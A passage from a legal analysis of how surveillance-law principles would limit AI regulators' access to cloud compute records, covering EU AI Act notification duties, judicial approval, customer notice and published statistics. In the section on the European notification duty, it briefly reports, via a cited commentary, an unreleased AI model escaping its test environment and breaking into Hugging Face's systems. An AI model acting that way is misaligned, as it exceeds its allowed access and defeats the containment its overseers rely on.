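None of these obviously covers routine reports to an AI regulator. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made providers report foreign customers' training runs, and records of those runs are customer records in the ordinary sense. Providers could have tried to solve this by writing consent into their contracts, though a customer might object that a clause nobody can refuse isn't consent. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised a related doubt, arguing that the emergency economic powers behind the proposal might not allow the department to regulate the transmission of information at all.

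The ban also covers only disclosures to federal, state and local bodies in the United States. The Act expressly lets a provider give customer records (but not contents) to anyone else, so a private auditor could receive B's allocation logs without a subpoena, as long as the auditor wasn't acting as an arm of the government. This exception would cover the proposal to have cloud providers report to accredited auditors, though compulsory reports would still count as surveillance under the Principles.

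The Act also gives little protection to records that never belonged to a cloud customer. If B owns its chips, its engineers are employees, not subscribers, so the job log showing when they work is an ordinary business record. Even if B rents its chips, the government could bypass the provider and ask B for the records. In either case, B's protection would come from the general rules on subpoenas, the Fourth Amendment and trade-secret law.

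Commercial secrecy can be strong protection in practice, although it serves the company. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition described customer information as a highly guarded asset of cloud resellers and said that sharing it even with their own suppliers would cause significant commercial harm. A reseller with that attitude will resist disclosure, which benefits its customers until the reseller decides that cooperation is better for business.

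### Is it wrong to grade records?

The best argument for grading records by how much protection they get is that some can do more harm than others. If a judge must apply the same high standard to a chip count and a folder of private letters, either the chip count becomes needlessly hard to get or the judge relaxes the standard for the letters. A single category also gives an agency that can't meet the standard a reason to claim that the information was never in the category. The Bureau of Industry and Security did something like this in 2024 when it suggested that some customer data was "not protected". With several levels, it could have conceded that the data was private and argued about how private it was.

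To argue against the third-party doctrine, the drafters' allies cite Justice Sotomayor, who quoted an earlier opinion that privacy is "not a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all". This is a good argument against a rule that people lose all their privacy in what they tell a bank. It is also a fair argument for grading protection, rather than giving every protected record the same level.

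Necessary and Proportionate allows stronger safeguards when a measure is especially intrusive, but never lets protection fall below a common minimum because of a label such as "subscriber data". The Stored Communications Act supports its claim that such labels become outdated. The Act still requires a warrant for messages that have been in electronic storage for 180 days or less, but sets easier requirements for older ones, even though they can be just as private.

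Congress has also expanded the list of subscriber records that the government can obtain by subpoena. Until 2001, the list covered a subscriber's name, address, phone number, length of service, types of service and telephone toll records. Congress then added session times, temporarily assigned network addresses and payment details, including card and bank account numbers. The records are as easy to obtain as before, but they now reveal much more. For a cloud customer, the additions are most of what makes these records sensitive.

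*Carpenter* exposed the same weakness in the Act's middle level. The police had followed the statute and obtained a court order for the phone records, but the Supreme Court held that this still violated the Fourth Amendment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* explains. Congress had classed all metadata together, and the Court had to separate the part that had become too revealing.

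On balance, the evidence against the labels is stronger than the evidence against grading records. A law that sorted compute records by what they reveal about people would protect names and login histories more than anonymous chip counts, and it would need regular revision as analysis improved. Such a law would be close to the purposive reading of the Principles. The drafters would probably still object to officials doing the sorting, and after 2001 that worry is hard to dismiss.

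### What authority do the Principles have?

Where the Principles and binding law differ, a court must apply binding law. An American judge can't quash a lawful subpoena for A's card number just because the Principles set a stricter standard.

The commentary defines Protected Information as information that "ought to be" fully protected, including information that the law currently protects only partly or not at all. The category is therefore a proposal about what the law should cover. The print edition, Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19's *Necessary & Proportionate* (2014), attributes the lack of full endorsement by international bodies to established human rights law, which inevitably doesn't deal precisely with new technology. The two groups try to mark which of their conclusions rest on settled law and which are new. They also acknowledge that African and Eastern European law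 was less well represented in the first version, which is a limitation for a text meant to apply worldwide.

The Necessary and Proportionate principles' list of supporters doesn't change their legal status. It includes individual European, Canadian and German parliamentarians and the conference of a British political party, but no legislature. The UN High Commissioner's 2014 criticism of the distinction between content and metadata carries more weight because it comes from the UN's own human rights office, but it is also persuasive rather than binding.

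The Principles are still useful, especially where binding law is unsettled, as it is for chip readings after *Chatrie*, or where a legislature is writing new rules. A legislature drafting a compute reporting law can choose its own categories and doesn't have to copy a list of subscriber details from 2001.

Even the treaties behind the Principles are disputed when surveillance crosses borders. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and binds the United States. But Necessary and Proportionate cites a leaked briefing note from the UN negotiations that followed the Snowden disclosures, in which the US government denied that the Covenant's privacy duties apply outside its territory. The UN Human Rights Committee sharply criticised that position. The dispute matters for compute records because the 2024 reporting proposal targeted foreign customers and the Chip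 Security Act targets chips abroad. The Stored Communications Act is more protective than the US government's treaty position in one respect, because its limits on disclosing customer records do not distinguish between American and foreign customers.

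## What would a state have to show before taking protected compute records?

Under the first seven Principles, a state that wants protected compute records needs a public law, a serious aim, a method that works and intrudes as little as possible, and a judge's approval. A regulator with good evidence about one customer might meet these conditions. Most standing reporting duties would not, because they routinely send certain records to the state without suspicion of anyone in particular, and the May 2014 text ties access to a specific threat. The July 2013 text had a lighter test that some of these duties could have passed.

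The conditions below apply only if the records are Protected Information. Customer B's job logs are protected on either reading because they include its engineers' names. B's chip totals are protected only on the literal reading, and only if a company counts as a person, so a government could argue that it can take the totals without meeting these conditions.

### Law, aim and method

The legality principle requires a clear public law, and the EU AI Act is at least public and passed by a legislature. EFF and ARTICLE 19 add, in a legal analysis published by Necessary and Proportionate, that secret guidelines don't count as law and that a surveillance law should specify whom officials may monitor, for how long, and when they must destroy the data. A statute that let a ministry demand "any compute records it considers relevant" would fail, as would an informal arrangement between a ministry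 and a cloud company.

The Principles accept fewer aims than human rights treaties do. The European Convention, for example, includes a country's economic well-being. According to the same analysis, the Principles follow Germany's Constitutional Court, which allows deeply intrusive measures, such as police searches of a computer, only against a "concrete threat" to something like life, liberty or the foundations of the state. Stopping an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon would qualify, but protecting domestic chip sales would not. The Principles also forbid discrimination by national origin, which would be a problem for a rule aimed at foreign customers, like the American proposal of 2024.

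Adequacy means that the method has to be effective, though it needn't succeed every time. Compute is an imperfect sign of danger, so the method's effectiveness depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

Due process requires approval in advance except in life-threatening emergencies, and Necessary and Proportionate expressly says that the risk of losing evidence doesn't justify acting first. This would cause trouble with chip readings that a provider deletes after 30 days. Compelled preservation is itself surveillance, so a regulator couldn't order the provider to keep the readings while it prepared its case, and would have to go to a judge quickly.

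### Taking the least revealing record

Under the necessity principle, the state must use the least harmful means available. This is a higher standard than the Strasbourg court's, which Necessary and Proportionate describes as placing "necessary" somewhere between "indispensable" and "useful".

Suppose a regulator needs to know whether B passed 10^25 operations. Published estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, so the regulator can't rely on them, but it can ask B. If it has reason to doubt the answer, a power meter on the building might show whether a large run took place, and the provider's record of chips and hours would give a good estimate of the total. B's job logs would add the engineers' names and working hours but wouldn't improve that estimate much, so the regulator couldn't justify taking them at this stage. It might be able to justify taking them later, for example to find out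 who had hidden the run.

Customer A, the student, used about a three-thousandth of the threshold. A request for every customer's records would therefore fail on necessity alone.

### Why it has to be a judge

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights preferred judges to supervise secret surveillance but accepted other bodies with enough power and independence from the agency conducting it. Necessary and Proportionate considers this too lenient and requires a judge's prior approval. Its analysis cites the United Kingdom, where the ministers responsible for the intelligence services also approved interception warrants on those services' advice.

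The judge must also understand the technology. With compute records, a competent judge would ask why the regulator assumed the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, and whether the provider could remove names before handing anything over.

Judges usually hear only the agency's side, and EFF and ARTICLE 19 think this is a major reason judges refuse so few applications. One remedy they describe is the Public Interest Monitor in Queensland, Australia, a lawyer who represents the affected person whenever an agency applies for surveillance. In a compute case, B could often appear for itself.

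### Two versions of the proportionality test

Necessary and Proportionate originally set two tests for proportionality, but the coalition rewrote that principle between 2013 and 2014, and the May 2014 text has one.

| | 2013: criminal investigations | 2013: purposes that put nobody at risk | 2014: enforcing law, national security, intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge | An "independent, impartial, and competent authority" | A judge |
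| Suspicion | High probability of a serious crime | None | High probability of a serious crime or a specific threat to a legitimate aim |
| Evidence | The records would contain evidence of the crime | No requirement | The records would very probably contain relevant and material evidence |
| Less invasive methods | Exhausted | Considered | Exhausted or futile |
| Amount of data | What is reasonably relevant; the state destroys or returns the rest | The same | What is relevant and material; the state destroys or returns the rest |
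| Use | By the specified authority, for the authorised purpose | The same | The same, and only for the authorised period |
| Core of the right | No requirement | No requirement | The surveillance must not undermine the essence of privacy or other freedoms |

The lighter 2013 test applied to purposes that wouldn't expose anyone to "criminal prosecution, investigation, discrimination or infringement of human rights". A ministry that wanted chip-hour records to forecast electricity demand could have used that test.

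The 2014 version dropped that test. The scope clause still extends the Principles to surveillance for "another governmental function", but the seven conditions in the new test apply only to surveillance for law enforcement, national security or intelligence gathering. The electricity ministry therefore still needs approval from a judge, who must consider how sensitive the data are, but the proportionality principle no longer lists what the ministry has to prove.

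Whether the seven conditions apply to an AI safety regulator depends on what "enforcing law" means. If it includes any agency that checks whether companies obey a statute, the conditions cover most of what the regulator does. If it means only policing, the regulator is in the same position as the electricity ministry. The broader meaning seems more natural, since an office that fines companies for breaking the AI Act is enforcing a law.

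The coalition's claim that the 2014 edits left the Principles' effect and intention unchanged is hard to accept as applied to regulators. If "enforcing law" is read broadly, the edits replaced three fairly easy conditions with seven demanding ones, and if it is read narrowly, they removed the list altogether. It would be hard to read the lighter test back into the 2014 text, because the authoritative version doesn't contain it and the legal analysis doesn't mention it when discussing proportionality.

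The coalition's statement is more believable as an account of what it intended. The strict test of 2013 covered only criminal investigations, so an intelligence agency could have asked for the lighter test by saying that its bulk collection put nobody at risk of prosecution. After the Snowden disclosures, the drafters had an obvious reason to prevent this. They may not have been thinking about safety regulators.

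### A request about one customer

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and runs a reporting tool for whistleblowers. Suppose an employee of B tells the office that B finished a run of 1.7 × 10^25 operations and never reported it. B denies this, but electricity readings from the building are consistent with the employee's claim. The office wants B's provider to disclose how many chips B used and how many hours they ran over those 90 days.

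Under the 2013 text, the result depends on what "investigation" means. If it includes regulatory investigations, the lighter test isn't available, because the purpose of the request is to find out whether B broke the law. The strict test doesn't fit either, since nobody is investigating a crime. If it means only criminal investigations, the office easily passes the lighter test as long as an independent body approves the request, because the office has already tried asking B and wants only the relevant figures.

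The 2014 test is harder to meet, mainly because of its first condition. A missed notification leads to a fine and is hard to call a serious crime, so the office would have to show a specific threat to a legitimate aim. Evidence that B's model can break into computer networks, and that B has given customers access without testing it, would probably be enough, but the missed notification alone probably wouldn't be. The office could argue that its notification system is itself a legitimate aim and that B's failure to notify threatens it, but that would make the condition meaningless, because any breach of a regulation would satisfy it.

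The office could meet the other six conditions. The provider's records would very probably show whether the run happened. The request is limited to one customer and a fixed period and excludes names, and disclosing a chip count clearly would not undermine the essence of privacy. The office would also have to destroy any extra material and refuse to pass the figures to bodies such as the tax authorities.

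### The European duty to notify

The EU already requires developers to report large models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of the developer learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. The developer may argue that the model nevertheless poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission publishes a list of models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, and can add models that nobody reported.

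B's run would cross the threshold on about day 54 of 90. Renting 10,000 chips is a deliberate decision, so B would presumably have known before it started that the run would cross the threshold, and the two weeks could start from then.

The Act might not cover B's model, however, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap. Its example is an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If the commentary is right, B could finish its run and use the model internally without notifying anyone. But the words "becomes known that it will be met" suggest an earlier duty, at least for a developer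 that plans to release the model. B's location wouldn't matter, since the Act covers developers anywhere who place models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The notification duty is in force. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the changes did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists eleven changes, none of them to the notification duty. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August under the heading "Simple request for information", but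 the lawyer Mätzler thought they were less simple than the heading suggested, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

If the notifications contain Protected Information, the duty fails the 2014 test. The problem is that nobody suspects the companies that have to report. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one large run in 20 produces a dangerous model and that 30 companies each report one run. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the models is dangerous is

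1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

That makes the duty look sensible as policy, but the 2014 test requires a high probability of a specific threat before the state gets access, and the chance for any particular company is still only 5%. The state may also take only what is relevant to the threat, and most of the reports would concern harmless runs. The test limits access to an authorised period, but the duty has no end date.

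Necessary and Proportionate goes further and calls mass surveillance disproportionate by definition, because it involves no targeting or reasonable suspicion. Its main example, the data retention law in *Digital Rights Ireland*, affected practically everyone in Europe. A duty on a few dozen AI developers covers far fewer people, and the threshold is a form of targeting, but the duty still doesn't depend on suspicion. To pass, a standing duty would have to be much narrower, such as a court order making B report its runs for a year after officials had caught it hiding a dangerous one.

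The lighter 2013 test didn't require suspicion, so an independent body might have approved a duty to report compute totals for research or planning. The European duty fits that test less well, because a notification brings the developer under further rules and exposes it to investigation if it breaks them.

### Inspection or surveillance?

Regulators can reply that this is the wrong test for a company reporting its own regulated activity. Factories report their emissions and firms file tax returns without anyone first suspecting them of a crime. Heim and colleagues make a similar comparison with banks and with airlines, which must keep passenger records and verify identities. EU law also treats some AI supervision as product inspection. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the AI Office acts as a "market surveillance authority" for the AI systems it supervises directly. Such authorities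 check whether products on sale are safe, and the Office's powers include information requests and on-site inspections.

Necessary and Proportionate, EFF and ARTICLE 19's commentary on the Principles, gives this argument some support. It notes that the compliance branch of Canada's tax agency works under very different legal limits from the agency's criminal investigators. It objects to data moving from one branch to the other, but doesn't suggest that the compliance branch should need evidence of a crime before reading a tax return.

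The Principles apply whatever the purpose, so calling a demand for records an inspection doesn't exempt it. The scope clause in the 2013 version of Necessary and Proportionate included "any other regulatory purpose", and the *Implementation Guide* covers surveillance justified by law enforcement, security, intelligence "or something else".

The regulators would do better to argue about the information. Like a factory's emissions report, B's statement that it used 1.7 × 10^25 operations describes a company's own industrial process and isn't obviously about anybody's communications. On the purposive reading it isn't protected, so the seven conditions don't apply. This argument wouldn't work for a report that included job logs, or for a developer who was a private individual. But few individuals will reach the threshold, because 10^25 operations on B's chips would cost about $26 million at the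 illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

This argument is much weaker if the cloud provider reports instead of the developer. The provider's figures come from records of what its customers did over a network. To find the customers above the threshold, it has to add up everyone's usage, including the student's. The intrusion on the student is slight, but the state has still ordered a company to analyse A's records on its behalf. The report must also identify B, so the state learns who rents from whom. EFF and ARTICLE 19 cite a 2012 South Korean ruling that rejected the collection of subscribers' data without a judge's approval because this meant "treating them as potential criminals". That objection applies far more to a provider's reports than to a company's own filing.

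Companies can lie when they report their own compute use. Heim and colleagues doubt that developers' reports will always be reliable, and criticise existing rules for lacking robust spot checks, meaning random inspections. Like standing duties, random checks of providers' records would fail the 2014 test because they don't depend on suspicion of the customer. A regulator that followed the Principles could let developers report their own totals, and request records from a provider only when it had evidence of a specific threat and a judge's approval.

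The EU has adopted the first half of that arrangement, but its procedure for checking developers doesn't follow the second. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission itself decides what access it needs to evaluate a model. This can include the source code and the infrastructure hosting the model, up to every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the Commission may use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and a developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. But a hosting system may also hold users' conversations, which are protected on both readings. Even the lighter test of 2013 would have required someone independent of the Commission to approve access to those conversations.

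## Would customers have to be told, and what would have to be published?

Under the Principles, a state that has a judge's approval to get a customer's records must still tell the customer, normally before it gets them, and publish figures on its requests. Telling customers would seldom hinder an AI regulator. Publishing detailed figures is harder, because so few companies train very large models that a table of requests could reveal which of them the state has investigated. Neither duty covers records that aren't Protected Information, such as the locations of chips in most large data centres.

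### Two versions of the notice rule

The May 2014 text of Necessary and Proportionate requires states to notify people of a decision to surveil them with enough time and information to challenge it. They should also see the material that officials gave the judge. EFF describes this as a chance to challenge the surveillance before it occurs. A state may delay notice under certain conditions, which the coalition changed between 2013 and 2014.

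| | July 2013 | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for delay | Notice would seriously jeopardise the purpose, or life is in imminent danger, *or* a judge approves the delay | Notice would seriously jeopardise the purpose, or life is in imminent danger, *and* a judge approves the delay |
| Latest date for notice | The end of the surveillance | When a judge finds that the risk has lifted |
| When the provider may tell the customer | If the state fails to | At any time |

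Read literally, the 2013 version of the Necessary and Proportionate principles let an agency delay notice based on its own assessment of the risk, without asking a judge. This was probably unintended, and the 2014 version corrects it but also drops the deadline for notice.

Suppose investigators follow an account's logins for six months, then spend two years building a case, and notice during that time would warn the suspect. The 2013 text requires notice by the end of month 6. Canadian wiretap law allows 90 days after the surveillance ends, so notice would be due around month 9, unless the investigators got an extension of up to three years at a time. EFF and ARTICLE 19 cite that law as a working example in the legal analysis from Necessary and Proportionate. Under the 2014 text, notice could wait until month 30, when the case is built.

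The old deadline would have forced investigators to warn the suspect in the middle of the case, or tempted them to prolong the surveillance. They could also have argued that the surveillance hadn't ended, because the Principles count analysing and retaining records as surveillance.

EFF and ARTICLE 19 knew that investigations can last a long time, and they sensibly suggest that notice may sometimes have to come before the risk has passed. But the principle's wording ties notice to the lifting of the risk. A law that followed the 2014 text could solve this by requiring the judge to reconsider the delay every few months.

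### What European courts require

In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that secret surveillance has to take place without the target's knowledge, but asked for other safeguards of equal strength. EFF and ARTICLE 19 reply that no such safeguards have emerged. They cite the United Kingdom, where judges neither approved most surveillance decisions beforehand nor effectively reviewed them afterwards. In a 2007 case about Bulgaria, the Court suggested that states should tell people about the surveillance once it was safe to do so, but the two groups read the judgment as not making this a general requirement.

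The European Court of Human Rights has since moved closer to the Principles. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria*, two lawyers and two NGOs brought a second Bulgarian case without claiming that anyone had watched them, according to the Court's *Information Note on the Court's case-law 258* (2022). The Court stated that everyone placed under surveillance must be notified as soon as notice no longer jeopardises the purpose of the surveillance, unless people have a remedy that doesn't depend on notice. It found Bulgaria's rule too narrow because Bulgaria notified only people whom it had surveilled unlawfully. The Court applied the same notice requirement to communications data that companies store for the authorities.

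So the Strasbourg court gives states a choice that the Principles don't. States can notify people, or they can let anyone who suspects surveillance complain to a body able to investigate. *Bulk interception regimes*, a guide to the Court's case law, explains that failing to notify people afterwards can't by itself be a violation, but that the need for notice depends on whether domestic remedies work.

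An open complaints body can examine a sensitive case without revealing that the case exists, but people have to suspect something before they complain. The applicants in *Ekimdzhiev* pointed out that Bulgarian authorities made tens of thousands of requests for stored data each year, while the responsible parliamentary committee received between one and four complaints. Customer B has lawyers and might complain on a hunch, but Customer A, a student renting eight chips, would have no reason to.

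Later rulings treat the lack of notice as one failing among several. In *Pietrzak*, the European Court of Human Rights criticised a Polish surveillance law that never required the authorities to inform their targets, even when telling them would have done no harm. The Court's *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024) lists this alongside weak judicial approval and poor protection for lawyers' communications. Privacy International's *Pietrzak and others v Poland* records that the group intervened in the case with ARTICLE 19 and EFF.

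Notice also has to be informative. The European Court of Human Rights' *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026) concerned "integrity tests", in which undercover officers stage a situation to see whether, for example, a doctor will take a bribe. Hungarian law required the authorities to tell people when a test had ended, but the notice didn't reveal the officers' methods. The Court found a violation, and its registry lists the lack of access to this information among the reasons. A message telling B only that "a government request about your account has closed" would have the same defect.

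The Court of Justice of the European Union has also ruled on notice. SCL's *CJEU considers police access to data in a mobile telephone* (2024) describes how Austrian police tried to unlock a man's phone after finding 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. They had no authorisation and didn't tell him, so he found out only while challenging the phone's seizure. The court's press release, *Access by the police to data contained in a mobile telephone* (2024), explains that such access needs prior approval from a court or independent authority. The judgment also requires the police to tell the owner the grounds for the approval once doing so would no longer endanger their work.

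### A request, a reporting duty and a smuggling case

When the AI Office asks B's provider for the number of chips B used and the hours they ran, telling B in advance would hinder the investigation very little. B already knows about the suspicion because the office asked B first, and B can't delete its provider's invoices.

The supporting material is harder to disclose, because the case began with a tip from one of B's employees. If B sees everything the office gave the judge, it may work out who the employee was. The eighth principle has no exception for this, so the judge would have to let the office remove identifying details while leaving B enough information to respond.

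A needs notice more than B does, because A does not know that any official is interested. Suppose a ministry wants A's login times and minute-by-minute chip readings, and A gets two weeks to object. If the provider deletes readings after 30 days and the oldest are already 20 days old, it will delete those before the two weeks are up. A judge could order the provider to preserve them, but that order is itself surveillance, so A should hear about it as well.

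Under a standing reporting duty, a government might argue that customers need no separate notice because they can read the published law. That argument is good when B files its own report, since B knows exactly what it sent, but poor when the cloud provider reports on B. The legality principle already requires a public law that gives people advance notice of how it will apply, so if publication were enough, the eighth principle would add nothing. The European Court of Human Rights doesn't accept publication as enough either. It found Bulgaria's notification arrangements too narrow even though Bulgaria had officially published its rules on stored data.

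The provider or the state would therefore have to tell B each time a report named it, and tell it the reported figure. B could then object that the total came from several small jobs rather than one large training run. The provider adds up A's usage without reporting it, so no official has made a decision about A in particular, and a clear explanation when A opens the account is probably enough.

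Smuggling is the kind of case for which the principles allow delayed notice. Suppose investigators believe that B is shipping chips to China through a subsidiary, and they want six months of login addresses to see who is working with whom. If B learns of the request, it can move the chips. A judge could reasonably approve a delay and order that B be notified once investigators have seized the chips or dropped the case.

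Suppose A once logged in from the same hotel network as one of B's engineers, so A's name appears in the results. A isn't a suspect, but the state has obtained A's records. The judge should consider separately whether to notify A, since telling a student who has never heard of B would probably not warn anyone.

### Who is the user?

The 2014 principle refers first to "those whose communications are being surveilled" and then to "the User affected", without defining "user". When a company rents the chips and its staff run the jobs, the state could notify the company, the staff or both.

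Who would have to be told depends on the record. B's invoice for 10,000 chips concerns only B, but a job log showing when the engineer rlopez worked also concerns rlopez. Telling B doesn't guarantee that rlopez will find out, because B might prefer to keep an investigation quiet or might be in a dispute with rlopez. The provider usually has contact details only for whoever manages the account, so the practical course is to notify B and require it to pass the notice on to every employee named in the log.

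Notifying everyone named in a log would be tedious if it held hundreds of names, so officials would have a good reason to ask for a log without names. The burden would be far greater if the state took training data containing conversations with chatbot users, because each identifiable user would have a claim to notice.

The company has its own claim, at least in Europe. Bulgaria argued that its rules on stored data couldn't affect the two NGOs because organisations there can't be criminally liable. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed and held that organisations' communications are "correspondence" under the Convention. It also criticised Bulgaria for notifying only individuals and for denying organisations a remedy. Vassileva (2026), in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, explains that the Court found in February 2026 that Bulgaria also lacked effective safeguards against secret agents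 infiltrating organisations. So B could expect notice about its engineers' login records, but a chip count alone may not be correspondence.

### Secrecy orders

American law starts from nearly the opposite position. Under the Stored Communications Act, an agency that obtains customer records other than the contents of communications doesn't have to tell the customer, even afterwards. The provider may tell the customer unless a court forbids it. The court must forbid it if it has reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, put evidence or witnesses at risk, seriously jeopardise an investigation or unduly delay a trial. The court decides how long the ban lasts.

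A judge is involved, and the grounds partly overlap with those in the eighth principle. The larger gap comes when the order expires, because the government still has no duty to tell A that it has A's card number and chip readings. A will find out only if the provider decides to tell A.

In some cases no judge has to approve the secrecy first. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing information from a communications provider. It can also forbid the provider to reveal the letter, although the provider may then ask for a court review. It is unclear whether these letters cover a company that only rents out chips. EFF and ARTICLE 19 infer from the Snowden disclosures that American authorities can make US companies produce data from servers abroad and forbid them to tell the customers or the countries concerned.

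It makes more sense to read the 2014 Principles as letting a judge silence a provider only while the state's own notice is on hold than as ruling out secrecy orders altogether. Read literally, the statement that providers "should be free to notify individuals" does rule them out, but a delay approved by a judge would be pointless if the provider could tell the suspect immediately.

### What the state would have to publish

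According to Necessary and Proportionate, notice lets a customer challenge a decision, while published figures let voters judge whether the law is working. The ninth principle calls for publishing the number of requests that judges approved and rejected, broken down by provider and by the authority, type and purpose of the investigation, with the number of individuals affected by each. The 2013 version didn't require the number of individuals or the breakdown by authority.

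With invented figures, the lines on compute records in a country's annual report might look like this:

| Provider | Authority | Records | Type and purpose of investigation | Approved | Rejected | Individuals affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | Police | Names, cards, IP addresses | Criminal: fraud | 61 | 4 | 66 |
| Provider 1 | AI regulator | Chip counts and hours | Regulatory: unreported models | 2 | 1 | 0 |
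| Provider 1 | AI regulator | Job logs | Regulatory: unreported models | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| Provider 2 | Customs | Login addresses | Criminal: chip smuggling | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Provider 2 | AI regulator | Every customer's total compute | None: standing reporting duty | – | – | 18,400 |

The column for records goes beyond the principle's minimum, which seems to include the type of investigation but not the type of record. This omission fits the text, which puts all protected records in one category. Without the column, though, readers couldn't distinguish a request for a chip count from one for 43 people's working hours.

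The zero in the second row is also misleading, because the requests affected two companies, which a column for organisations would show. The last row contains no requests, because the law requires the provider to report automatically. A report that only counted requests would therefore omit the measure that affects the most people.

Cloud companies publish figures too, and under the ninth principle states should not interfere with this. Necessary and Proportionate cites Google's reports to show that American requests for user data rose from 8,888 in 2010 to 12,271 in 2011. Google, Microsoft and Amazon still publish regular reports, sorted mainly by categories such as country, legal instrument and outcome. These reports are useful for spotting trends, but they don't generally show whether an agency wanted a customer's address or the hours the customer's chips ran. They also can't include requests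 that a government sends directly to an AI developer or a chip maker.

American law lets companies report national security requests only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. The government had been letting some companies publish figures in bands since 2013. In May 2014, perhaps in response, the drafters changed "the number" of requests in the ninth principle to "the specific number". A band that wide would be useless for tracking requests about large AI developers. If the government demanded records about each of 30 developers every month, it would make 360 requests in a year, which is still within the lowest band.

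### When the table identifies the company

Exact figures have the opposite problem, because they can reveal which customer a request was about. Suppose those 30 developers are spread evenly over six providers, so Provider 1 has five. The third row of the table then narrows the job-log request to five companies. Anyone who knows that only one of them has about 43 people working on its cluster can identify that company.

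Statistical offices often hide small numbers, but readers can sometimes work them out from the totals. If the report replaces that "1" with a dash but still prints a total of 64 approved requests for Provider 1, a reader can subtract the 61 and the 2. The state would have to hide a second figure or merge rows, and the table would soon no longer show who asked for what. EFF and ARTICLE 19 warn that "opaque, meaningless statistics" don't allow the public to assess surveillance, though they accept that some operational matters may have to stay secret.

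Identifying B could warn it about the smuggling investigation while a judge's delay is in force, or damage its reputation even if it has done nothing wrong. But exact figures matter more when there are few companies, because they can show whether a regulator keeps targeting the same one.

Publishing the most detailed rows later would be better than making them less specific, because the ninth principle requires specific numbers but sets no date for them. The state could release national totals every year and add each provider's row after notifying the customers in it. The delay would prevent tip-offs, though an innocent company might still face awkward questions a year or two later.

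### The unpublished American testing framework

A state may publish little about its dealings with AI companies. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

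The government soon released 132 pages, which according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, revealed very little. It then refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

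- the seven-page framework itself
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI labs, 46 pages in all, naming "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release

Most of this concerns model testing, not surveillance of communications. The 28 messages come closer to surveillance, because the government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Corporate names are only arguably protected, but any private individuals on the lists would be protected, even though the framework is voluntary.

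The government could keep the partners' names secret and still comply with the ninth principle by publishing how many customers' details it had obtained. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for a list of who has early access to a powerful model, because hackers would know whom to attack, but the argument is much weaker for the rules themselves. The principle requires states to tell people enough to understand the scope of their surveillance laws, and at least some of the seven pages of rules could probably be published safely.

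The missing legal authority is a worse problem. Allen maintains that the framework has none, and outsiders can't check this while the government withholds the record it says covers the subject. Allen also accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies. The public can't rule out either accusation without knowing the rules. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed in early November.

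### An independent overseer

The tenth principle partly makes up for what a state can't publish. It requires an independent body that can see secret material, check the state's published figures and announce whether the state acted lawfully. For compute records, this body could compare the regulator's list of requests with the providers' lists and read the entries that aren't public yet. It has to exist in addition to any oversight by another branch of government, so the judge who approved a request can't also fill this role.

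The European Court of Human Rights found several faults in one such body, Bulgaria's surveillance bureau. Only one of its five members had legal training and experience. Prosecutors and the security agency didn't give it full access to their files, and it complained that the main surveillance agency had repeatedly supplied incorrect information. The bureau also couldn't order anyone to destroy records.

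Routine business records are especially easy to leave without oversight. EDRi's *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens' privacy rights* notes that Polish courts had to approve wiretaps, though they granted up to 99% of requests, while no outside body oversaw police access to phone billing and location data. If a country assigned an overseer to its intelligence agencies but not to its AI regulator, the regulator's access to cloud invoices would likewise have no outside oversight.

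### Remedies, destruction and whistleblowers

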